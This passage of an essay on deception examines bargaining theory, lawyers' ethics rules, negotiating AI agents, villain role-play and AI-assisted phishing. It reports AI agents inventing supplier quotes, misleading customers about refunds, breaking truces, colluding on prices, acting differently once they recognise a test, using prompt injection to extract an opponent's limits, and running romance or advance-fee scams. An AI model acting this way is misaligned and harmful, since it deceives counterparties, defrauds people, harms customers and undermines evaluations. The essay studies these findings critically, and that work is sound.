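which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. (Buyers with values below 1/4 and sellers with costs above 3/4 never trade in this equilibrium, so they may as well write their true numbers.)

A buyer with v = 0.9 offers 0.683 and a seller with c = 0.1 asks 0.317, so they trade at 0.5, as they would have if both had been honest. If instead v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, she offers 0.483 and he asks 0.517, so they do not trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited them both. In general, they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The average total gain is 9/64 (0.141), compared with 1/6 (0.167) when offers are honest, so shading destroys about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

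Yet nobody in this equilibrium has to believe anything false. A seller who knows the buyer's formula can work out from an offer of 0.683 that the buyer's true value is 0.9. Each side allows for the other's tactic, as players do with equilibrium bluffing in poker. The waste comes from both sides holding out for a better price.

An honest trader does badly here. Suppose the seller keeps to his formula while the buyer always writes her true value:

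| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Both shade | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Only the seller shades | 0.052 | 0.107 |

When she is honest, many of the lost trades go through, but he takes most of the benefit. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, they now trade at 0.558, which gives her a gain of 0.042 and him 0.158. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if both were honest than if both shaded, but each does better by shading whatever the other does.

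Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, also in 1983, that no bargaining rules can secure every worthwhile trade without either bringing in outside money or making someone take part at an expected loss. Their theorem applies when the buyer's and seller's private values are independent and they cannot be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, no rules that avoid both outside money and expected losses can beat the expected gain of 9/64 that bargainers already achieve in the double auction, even though they shade their offers. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, showed that for most other beliefs the traders might hold, the auction's equilibria fall short of the best that such rules can achieve.

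Other rules can remove the incentive to shade, but they lose some trades or need outside money. If an outsider fixes the price at 0.5 and the two can only accept or refuse, neither gains by pretending. But a buyer at 0.9 and a seller at 0.6, who would have traded in the double auction, now cannot, and the average gain falls to 1/8. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) puts the maximum loss at half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Alternatively, the buyer could pay the seller's stated cost while the seller receives the buyer's stated value. Both then do best by being honest, but somebody else has to fund the difference, which is as large as the whole gain from the trade. Competition loses less where it is available. In numerical examples of a related auction, half a dozen traders on each side were enough to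 secure almost all the gains.

The theorem is a good reason to tolerate hidden limits, since a ban on shading would be hard to enforce and bargaining rules that avoid the problem would be costly. It is a much weaker reason to tolerate invented quotes, because a bargainer can give up lying about other people's prices and still shade her own.

### Where lawyers draw the line

Lawyers negotiate on behalf of other people, as AI agents have begun to do, and their professional rules distinguish between silence, shading the truth and making false statements. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which US states base their codes, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. They must also disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality prevents it. Otherwise, lawyers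 have no general duty to tell the other side relevant facts, according to UT Law CLE, the University of Texas's continuing-education programme for lawyers, which cites the first official comment on the rule.

Under the second comment, which concerns bluffing, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are by convention "ordinarily" not statements of material fact. So a lawyer who says her client will not take less than $200,000, knowing that he would take $150,000, ordinarily does not break the rule. Hope Todd, in an ethics column for the District of Columbia Bar, describes the rule as permitting "a degree of guile".

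This permission is narrow. According to the legal column *Office of the General Counsel*, a lawyer may not settle a case while concealing that the client has died, or misstate how much insurance cover is available. Under the bar association's Formal Opinion 06-439, a lawyer may say that a company does not wish to pay more than $50 when its board has authorised more, but may not say that the board formally rejected any higher figure. The claim about the board is a false statement of fact rather than bargaining posture.

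Lawyers disagree even about whether they may misstate a client's limit. *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)*, a post on the blog Indisputably, argues against the view that they may do so freely. It stresses the word "ordinarily" and cites two of the association's opinions, including 06-439.

To an outsider, the comment may look like permission to lie. The lawyer with the $200,000 figure says something she believes is false, and she presumably hopes it will have some effect. The usual reply is that both sides know the convention, so nobody takes the figure as a report of the client's limit, and a statement that nobody is expected to believe is not a lie.

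That reply claims too much, because a figure that nobody gave any weight would be useless. A better version, borrowed from the double auction, is that an experienced listener discounts the figure by roughly the right amount and ends up no worse informed than before. This is plausible between two lawyers who settle cases every month, but much less so between someone who bargains for a living and someone selling her late mother's house. There is also no settled convention yet about how far to discount a claim in an email from a software agent.

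By the same reasoning, inventing a competitor's quote is worse than inventing a limit. Listeners have reason to doubt what a bargainer says about her own limit, because only she knows it and it may change during the talks. A competitor's price is a fact about someone else, and a supplier may reasonably rely on it when deciding what he has to match.

### Agents that learned to haggle

Machines learned some of these tactics well before the current chatbots. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to negotiate in English with a partner over how to divide a pile of books, hats and balls. The whole pile was worth 10 points to each side, but the two sides valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

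The first network was trained to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, and it gave in too easily. The researchers improved it with reinforcement learning, in which it practised against a fixed copy of the original network, and with planning. When planning, a network drafted ten possible replies, simulated five continuations of the conversation after each, and sent the reply with the best expected score.

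Some of the improved networks then began to request items that had no value to them so that they could concede them later. In one dialogue, the network and a human had to divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had value to the network. It offered the human the ball in return for everything else. When the human refused, it replied that it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. It scored 10 and the human 6. Nobody had taught it to do this. The people in the training data were generally honest, so a network that only imitated them would seldom produce such a message, but a network that picks messages by their expected score will send it whenever it has the highest one.

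In that exchange, the network asked for books it had no use for, and the human presumably drew the wrong conclusion. The network stated nothing false, so the trick is closer to paltering than to lying.

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" but give no rate, and their scores make it doubtful that hard bargaining helped against people. The network with both improvements beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it averaged 8.0 when there was a deal, but only 57 per cent of its talks ended in one, so its average over all talks was 4.6, slightly below the pliable imitator's 4.7. The people's own average fell from 5.8 against the imitator to 4.2 against the improved network. People often chose to get nothing rather than give in, and training with a simulated partner had not prepared the network for that.

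The same trade-off appears among language models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for a negotiating agent. They then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents, which all used GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained over the price of a chair and the terms of a tenancy or job. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest).

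Warm agents reached more deals. In the tenancy and job talks, where both sides could gain by trading one issue against another, they also earned more overall. Among talks that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned less. Dominant agents earned more in those talks, but the two sides' combined earnings were lower. These are correlations across prompts for one small model, and they do not establish anything about lying, since either kind of agent can be honest or dishonest. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report how often the agents made false statements.

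The agent that claimed the most for itself did not need to bluff. It used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that caused the opposing model to reveal its bargaining position. This is clearly manipulation, even though it involves no false statement. Whenever the opponent then proposed something worse than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" In the double auction, a seller who used this technique to learn that v is 0.9 could ask for 0.9 and keep the entire gain.

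Opposing agents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of counterparts, which hurt its overall ranking. That penalty came from the competition's scoring, and in a single sale between strangers the victim's annoyance does the winner no harm. The agent with the best combined results, by contrast, was instructed to analyse its goals, price range and walk-away point before talking, and to keep that analysis from the other side. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. Preparing and staying silent about its limits served it well, and Rule 4.1 allows both.

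### Invented quotes in a simulated business

The best evidence about outright lying comes from a business simulation described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on its final bank balance. It looks for suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Models are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

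Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) uses a strict definition of a lie. It counts a false statement only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models lied by this definition.

Claude Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. It also claimed to have dealt with the old supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and its supplier had refused to sell at $1.00, but it told a competing supplier that $1.00 was its current price, and the competitor matched it.

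Models targeted customers and rivals as well as suppliers. Earlier Claude models lied to customers about paying refunds, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 made agreements with rivals in the Arena and then broke 11 truces. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Both kept quiet about the other side's mistake, which is harder to defend than keeping quiet about one's own limit.

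Honesty did not guarantee good conduct either. Andon Labs found no lies by Claude Opus 4.8, but the model took part in price-fixing. In one case it raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent after agreeing with its rivals to do so. A cartel can harm customers even when its members are honest with each other and keep their promises.

### How much of the success came from lying?

Individual lies seem to have saved money. If the competing supplier sold the soda at the price it had matched, Opus 5.5 saved 26 per cent on each can. Claude World, a website that summarises Andon Labs' results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier got a 40 per cent discount after falsely telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them. But nobody ran the same negotiation without the lie, and a plain request might have won part of the discount.

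Comparing whole years gives a different picture. These are average final balances from September 2026, with whether Andon Labs had found the model lying to suppliers:

| Model | Final balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found |
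| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Lying was neither necessary nor sufficient for success in this simulation. The most profitable model never lied. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote and proposed cartels. It still finished the Arena behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, neither of which had lied in Andon Labs' tests. GPT-5.5 had also earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7, while quoting real prices and refunding every customer.

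None of this shows that lying is useless, because the models differ in stock-keeping, memory and pricing as well as in honesty. GPT-6 Astra might have made more money if it had lied. The balances also vary between runs, by around $1,000 to $2,000 for several of these models, so the order in the lower half of the table means little. A proper test would put one model through the same year with and without a truth constraint. The closest to this is the meeting-scheduling experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence*, where agents told to deceive got their preferred slot far more often than agents told only to persuade.

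The models' awareness of being tested is a further complication, because it can change how they behave. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of a simulation. A model that reasons this way may lie more in the test than it would to a real wholesaler. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. The model suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were traps, ordered too little to get wholesale prices, haggled weakly and came twelfth.

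Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it. They speculate that its limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the conduct than on how much harm it would do. If they are right, such a model would lie most when its claims are hardest for the other side to check, as in private haggling.

### Honest agents among dishonest ones

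An honest agent may do worse in this market. In the double auction, a buyer who bids her true value against a seller who shades gets about a quarter less than if she had shaded too. Opus 4.8's results seem to support this. Opus 4.7, which invented quotes, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

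But most of that damage came from believing other people's lies, not from refusing to lie. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty, set its prices too high to compete and rewrote its strategy notes about a hundred times per run. It did much better when the testers reduced its reasoning, which should not have helped if honesty had been the main problem. GPT-5.1 had earlier done badly for a similar reason, quoted in Futurism as "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". GPT-6 Astra was honest and did better than every model that lied.

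An honest agent therefore needs to be hard to fool. It can decline to name its limit, open with a low offer, ask to see the rival's invoice and walk away, all without saying anything false. Some of this requires the same knowledge that a liar uses, since an agent that cannot imagine why a supplier would invent a membership fee will probably pay it. A developer who removed all understanding of deception from a model to make it honest would give its users a negotiator that is easy to fool, like Opus 4.8.

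Even a shrewd, honest agent cannot fully protect its user from the effects of other people's dishonest agents. A supplier who has matched several invented quotes will eventually stop matching quotes or demand proof of each one. Buyers with genuine quotes then lose the discount or pay for the checking.

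## Fiction and role-play: writing and acting deceptive characters

A novelist who writes a con man's speech is not trying to make readers believe it, unlike a bargainer who invents a quote to fool a supplier. The con man may convince a widow in the story that her savings will double by spring, but the novelist makes no such claim to the reader. No real person comes to believe the false claim, so the speech does not meet the second clause of the behavioural definition of deception.

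*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, makes the same distinction between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speakers know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views, like an actor's line or a devil's advocate's argument. By this standard, most fiction involves no deception. Games like Diplomacy permit deception, but a false promise in one is not performative, because the liar needs the other player to believe it.

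Detective stories are a partial exception, because the novelist leads readers to suspect the wrong man and so gives them a false belief about what happened in the story. But readers bought the book hoping to be misled, and Anthropic counts a false belief as deception only if the person has not consented to it and would not consent if they understood what was happening.

Writing a deceptive character can be defended as performance only if the audience knows it is a performance and nobody passes the text on as real. A novel normally meets both conditions, though not for every sentence. A reader's comment on thezvi, a blog that covers AI, gives the example of a novelist writing about a battle. She might want a model to point out that a soldier can't reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke of Wellington was at the other end of the field. Her readers may believe the detail about muskets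 and treat the duke's position as invented, or the other way round.

### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to. Claude should not tell someone it loves a gift it dislikes, or mislead people through technically true statements or selective emphasis. But these rules cover only sincere assertions. Claude can write a persuasive essay for a view it does not hold, play a liar, or even lie to a user who has asked it to.

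Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else is a separate question, and Anthropic's answer depends on the likely harm. Compiling a report on manipulative tactics or building deceptive scenarios to test AI systems might be fine, but helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm is not.

OpenAI reaches a similar result by ranking instructions. The October 2025 version of its rulebook, the Model Spec, tells the assistant to comply with requests for role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a default that users and developers can override only by explicit instruction. They cannot override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not list creative writing among the main changes made to the Model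 Spec in August 2026.

Anthropic considers whether anyone will take the words as a claim, while OpenAI considers whether someone entitled to ask for them has done so. Both tests give the same answer for a novelist who wants a villain's monologue, but they could give different answers when one person writes the instructions and another receives the replies, as with most companion chatbots.

### A companion that stays in character

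A companion chatbot plays a friend or partner, sometimes for months. Its user knows that it is software and may have picked its name, but she may still half believe it when it writes that it has missed her. Unlike an actor's line to another character, the message responds to a real person's loneliness, and the role-play has no set end.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, partly because the user can always ask whether it thinks tarot can predict anything. The same reasoning suggests that role-play remains a performance as long as the user can step outside it and get a straight answer. Anthropic protects this ability by barring Claude from claiming to be human when someone "directly and sincerely" asks, even if a company has given it a new name and personality. The company may also have Claude decline to confirm which model it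 is, but Claude may never directly deny being Claude. It is hard to tell when a question is sincere, because a user who asks "are you real?" in the middle of a love scene may be playing her part or may really want to know.

Knowing that something is a performance protects people from deception much better than from manipulation. For example, a character who sulks whenever a lonely user wants to log off can keep her online without misleading her about anything.

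OpenAI's rules forbid the assistant from taking part in a relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones, and from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user admits to romantic feelings for the assistant. OpenAI rejects a reply that claims a special connection in return and tells the user not to worry about other people. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced further principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to the news site CW Pakistan, these bar the assistant from acting as a teenager's romantic partner, even within a fictional story.

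### A letter that works outside the story

A user might ask for a short story in which a swindler writes to a pensioner, with the letter included in full. The model hasn't lied to the user, who knows the letter is fiction. But the user can send the letter to a real pensioner, who won't know it came from a story. The harm is then the same as if the user had asked for a scam letter outright.

This loophole is hard to close because a user can add a fictional frame in one sentence, and the model cannot check how the text is used afterwards. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit scams, but the company says such violations are difficult to address through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the content. It handles them mainly at the level of the whole system, including through monitoring and enforcement. When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the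 assistant should usually assume good intentions and comply, and it should never question users about their intent in order to decide. This helps novelists, but it also helps scammers who don't reveal their plans.

OpenAI is stricter about content that would be dangerous no matter who had it. It prohibits detailed instructions for making weapons in any context, including fiction. Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, attempts to confuse the assistant into playing another persona should not affect how it interprets higher-ranking rules. OpenAI also has the assistant refuse to write political persuasion tailored to an individual, even when a user describes himself and asks it to change his own mind. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

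A scam letter is a harder case than a weapon recipe because nearly everything in it is ordinary, including the polite greeting, the plausible problem and the request. One reasonable test is how much of the text the story needs. A scene can convey the fraud by quoting two lines of the letter and showing the pensioner's hesitation and the swindler's impatience, and little of that would help a real fraudster. A request for a complete letter with a real bank's name and no characters around it involves little fiction. The test will sometimes fail, because a novel told in letters needs whole letters, and a fraudster could ask for such a novel to get them.

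### How well models play villains

The rules permit villains, but models may still play them badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with characters from published fiction. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sort the characters into four moral levels, and then drew 200 from each level, in 325 scenes. These are the average scores across all the models they tested:

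| Moral level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | Virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Self-serving and manipulative, but not necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| Villains | Out to harm others, like Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a profile of the character and a description of the scene, and had it continue from there. A language model then acted as judge. It listed every departure from the character's traits and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

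S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of these ratings, M is the highest of them and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and slips twice, with ratings of 3 and 2, gets 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. The gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains therefore amounts to about one extra point of severity per character, if the scenes are equally long. That is a consistent difference but not a huge one.

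Most of the drop came between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Scores fell only another 0.09 from the egoists to the villains. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. Step-by-step reasoning did not help models play villains. In seven models that can run with or without it, the average villain score was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

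In one scene, Maeve, a queen and master manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original, she takes on other people's forms to try to seduce him. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match in which she calls him an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote a wary exchange in which each probes the other for weaknesses. Yi and colleagues suspect that models replace scheming with rage because safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than aggression.

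General chatbot rankings did not predict skill at playing villains. Yi and colleagues compared models' scores for playing villains with their scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. GLM-4.6 had the highest villain score, 2.96, but ranked tenth on Arena. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but ranked fourteenth of 18 as a villain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both. Across all 18 entries, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out at about −0.02, which is effectively zero.

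The evidence that deceit in particular is the problem is weaker than it looks. Among villains, the traits with the highest average penalties included "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52), and negative traits in general drew higher penalties than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But "loyal" drew higher penalties than "manipulative" at every moral level where both occur, including villains (3.74 against 3.39), and safety training is unlikely to have taught models to avoid loyalty.

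Most characters also have several traits, so a penalty is hard to attribute to any one of them. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative. But Kate was among the five villains that models played worst, with an average penalty of 3.70, while Lilith was among the five they played best, with 1.89.

### Unable or unwilling?

Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training. The best evidence for this is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which outscored every other model on flawed-but-good characters (3.37) but scored only 2.56 on villains. It can evidently play a character well, and Anthropic's models have a reputation for strict safety training. But the two lowest villain scores came from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which the researchers do not single out as strongly aligned, and Grok 4 scored about the same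 as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study did not test a version of any model without safety training, so the comparison relies on the models' reputations for how strictly they were trained.

Another possible cause is a scarcity of examples, since villains make up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the full collection. But scarcity does not fit the main drop, because egoists are more common in the collection than paragons and models still play them much worse. The scoring may also have relied on too simple an idea of scheming. The judge gave Claude Opus 4.1's Maeve the maximum penalty for offering vital information in exchange for little, which a good manipulator might well do as bait.

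Even if safety training is the cause, a bad performance could reflect reluctance rather than inability. The instruction to be an expert actor was meant to separate the two, but a model can accept the part and still soften it. Claude models newer than the ones Yi and colleagues tested clearly could deceive, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending simulation although nobody had asked them to. The comparison is loose because the versions differ. But if both findings held for a single model, that would be a bad result for its developer, who would have lost convincing fictional villains without stopping the model from lying to suppliers.

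A better experiment would train one model for honesty, as Casey and colleagues did with Qwen3.6-27B, and compare the villains it writes before and after. If the later ones were less well written, the researchers could give the model a few examples of well-written scheming. A quick recovery would mean the training had suppressed the ability without removing it. The training would then do little harm to fiction, but it would also give little protection against anyone willing to supply the examples.

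### Does writing a schemer take a schemer's skill?

There is a good case that portraying manipulation well requires the ability to manipulate. If so, a developer cannot remove that ability and still have a model that writes manipulative characters well. To write Iago, Shakespeare had to work out what Othello feared, which hint would make the fear worse, and when Iago should seem unwilling to say more. A real manipulator has to work out the same things. The two activities are even closer for a language model, because both consist of producing text, and a real con man could use the speech a model writes for a fictional one.

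The reply is that an author has a much easier target. Othello believes Iago because Shakespeare wrote him that way. The audience has already accepted the story and only has to believe that Othello, in his state, would fall for the trick. They usually see the trick as it happens, but it would fail if a real target saw it. A real target can also go quiet, ring the bank or ask her son, and a manipulator, unlike a novelist, has to respond to whatever she does.

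In the villain study, the judge checked whether characters stayed true to their profiles. The study didn't test whether what the schemers said would have deceived or manipulated a real person. GLM-4.6's high score therefore isn't evidence that it would be good at fraud, and Claude's low scores give little reassurance that it would be bad at it.

The reply seems right about novels and short stories. Writing them takes an understanding of how manipulation works, which any model trained on a library of fiction will have picked up, but not the skill of adapting to someone who resists. The reply is much less convincing for live role-play. When a user asks a model to play a con man and try to get a made-up password out of her, she can refuse, stall or catch him in a contradiction, and the model has to respond. She is probably less guarded than she would be with a stranger, because she knows it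 is a game, but otherwise the model is doing most of what a real con man does. This also makes the exercise useful to someone who wants to practise saying no.

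## Simulated phishing and decoys: deception used to protect people and networks

In role-play, someone can practise saying no to a con man she knows is fake. Many employers give their staff similar practice without warning. They imitate real phishing emails, which try to get people to click a harmful link or give up a password, and see who falls for the imitations. Security teams also deceive attackers, using decoy computers and chatbots that pose as victims. Unlike poker players or readers of detective stories, the targets don't know that deception is under way, so these practices need a different justification.

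### A phishing campaign run by an employer

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, ran a series of these campaigns in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The centre's leadership told its IT staff to run the campaigns, partly to satisfy outside regulators, and its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the study. The IT staff then set the email system to let the messages through. In each of two months, they got this setting wrong for one group of employees, and the filter quarantined nearly every message sent to that group.

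About once a month, each employee received a fake email with a pretext such as an account problem or a document to read. In most groups, clicking the link opened a page that explained the email was a test and gave advice on spotting the next one. The system recorded the click, the time spent on the page and whether the employee finished the training. The centre assured staff that their results would not affect their jobs, and the outside researchers saw only anonymous records.

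An email like this meets the behavioural definition of deception and can have the same wording as a criminal's. A similar exercise at a university, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), used some emails based on real criminal campaigns. The test differs from a real attack because the organisation has authorised it, staff know that such tests happen, a click leads to an explanation, and nobody steals anything.

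Consent is the weakest part of this defence. Staff in San Diego knew about the tests but not when they would come, and they could hardly opt out of their employer's security policy. Disclosure was also incomplete. Employees who did not click got no debriefing, and a control group saw only an error page when they clicked, because the researchers needed a comparison to find out whether the explanations worked. A nurse in that group might never have learned that the email was a test, and deceiving her is justified mainly because the click did her no harm.

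Researchers can sometimes get full consent. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails about their own workplaces, after telling them that all the emails were fake. A field test would have meant sending real workplaces deceptive messages that named colleagues and shared projects. The emails came in four levels of personal detail, and the odds that a participant would choose to click rose by 28 per cent with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Full consent also makes a study less realistic, because people who know that every message is fake may behave differently from how they would in a busy inbox.

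### Does the training work?

The San Diego trial covered 19,789 employees over eight months. The centre randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950. Four groups saw different kinds of training page, and the control group saw the error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more: the least effective fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients and the most effective 30.8 per cent. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

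Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on later tests than those who were offered one but did not finish it. This might be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt it, because people who finished a static page of advice did no better than those who closed it. But the interactive exercises took more effort, so finishing one may be a better sign that someone is careful.

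*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. Over a twelve-month programme of fake emails and immediate feedback, the share of employees who fell for them dropped from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. The paper reports a 52 per cent reduction within six to eight months, but states that its design did not fully rule out other causes. Such a fall can also occur if the later emails are easier to spot. In San Diego, the emails varied so much in difficulty that changing their order could have produced a fall of this size, or hidden one.

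Other large studies suggest that training can backfire. In a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, cited by Ho and colleagues, people who received the training clicked more often than those who did not. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one test clicked on the following one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not.

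Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because people learn that a click has no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the page used emotional framing or urged people to report suspicious emails. However, everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click, as the error page in San Diego made possible.

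*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) adds, partly from interviews with 25 employees, that training can leave people misinformed and overconfident. The case for simulated phishing as a way of teaching is therefore weak, but the case for it as a way of measuring risk is better. An employer could hardly have learned from a quiz that most of its staff would click on something within eight months, and knowing this is a good reason to pay for safeguards that limit the damage from a click. But employers can establish this without sending fake emails every month indefinitely.

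### What criminals gain from the same skill

In 2024, an early experiment suggested that AI could already write targeted phishing emails as well as people could. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails and learned the truth afterwards. An AI tool looked up public information about each target and wrote a personal message. Czybik and colleagues later ran a much larger test on about 7,700 people at a university, as part of its security training. These are the shares of recipients who clicked:

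| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |

The tie in the 2024 experiment overstates how well the AI compares with human experts, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different email for each person. Each group also had only about 25 people. In the larger test, people who personalised each message did more than twice as well as the AI. The overall rates were also much lower, perhaps because these recipients had not signed up to receive emails from researchers.

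AI's main advantage is cost. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising an email at about $0.03, or about $0.30 per click at a 10 per cent click rate. A person who spent ten minutes on each email would need about 40 minutes of work per click, even at the higher click rate of human-written emails. The researchers ran the models on their own computers, as a criminal could, so no AI company could notice or refuse the request.

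AI may also be able to replace people in frauds that depend on a long relationship. In romance-baiting, scammers befriend or court someone for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficked. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and building trust, mostly by texting from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, for example to translate messages and draft replies.

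The researchers also tested whether AI could build trust alone. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) installed it for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and several praised it as a good listener.

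This experiment is good evidence that an AI can win people's trust over a week, but it does not show that AI outperforms real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. Both asked for something much smaller than a person's savings. Insiders said syndicates let only senior staff handle the final stage, when victims hand over money.

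Existing safeguards did little to stop the agent. A single instruction made the models deny being AI, which Anthropic's current rules forbid when someone sincerely asks. Three commercial content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations the researchers tested, probably because warm, attentive messages look harmless. The experiment also deceived its volunteers. An ethics board allowed this because the volunteers faced little risk, telling them in advance would have ruined the test, and they received a full explanation at the end.

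### Will current models run a scam?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, but that may be changing. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, asked ten current models to play a seller who gives away furniture but wants the delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". Each model had 120 conversations with simulated buyers, also played by that model, and the buyer paid in advance in 61 per cent of them. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each.

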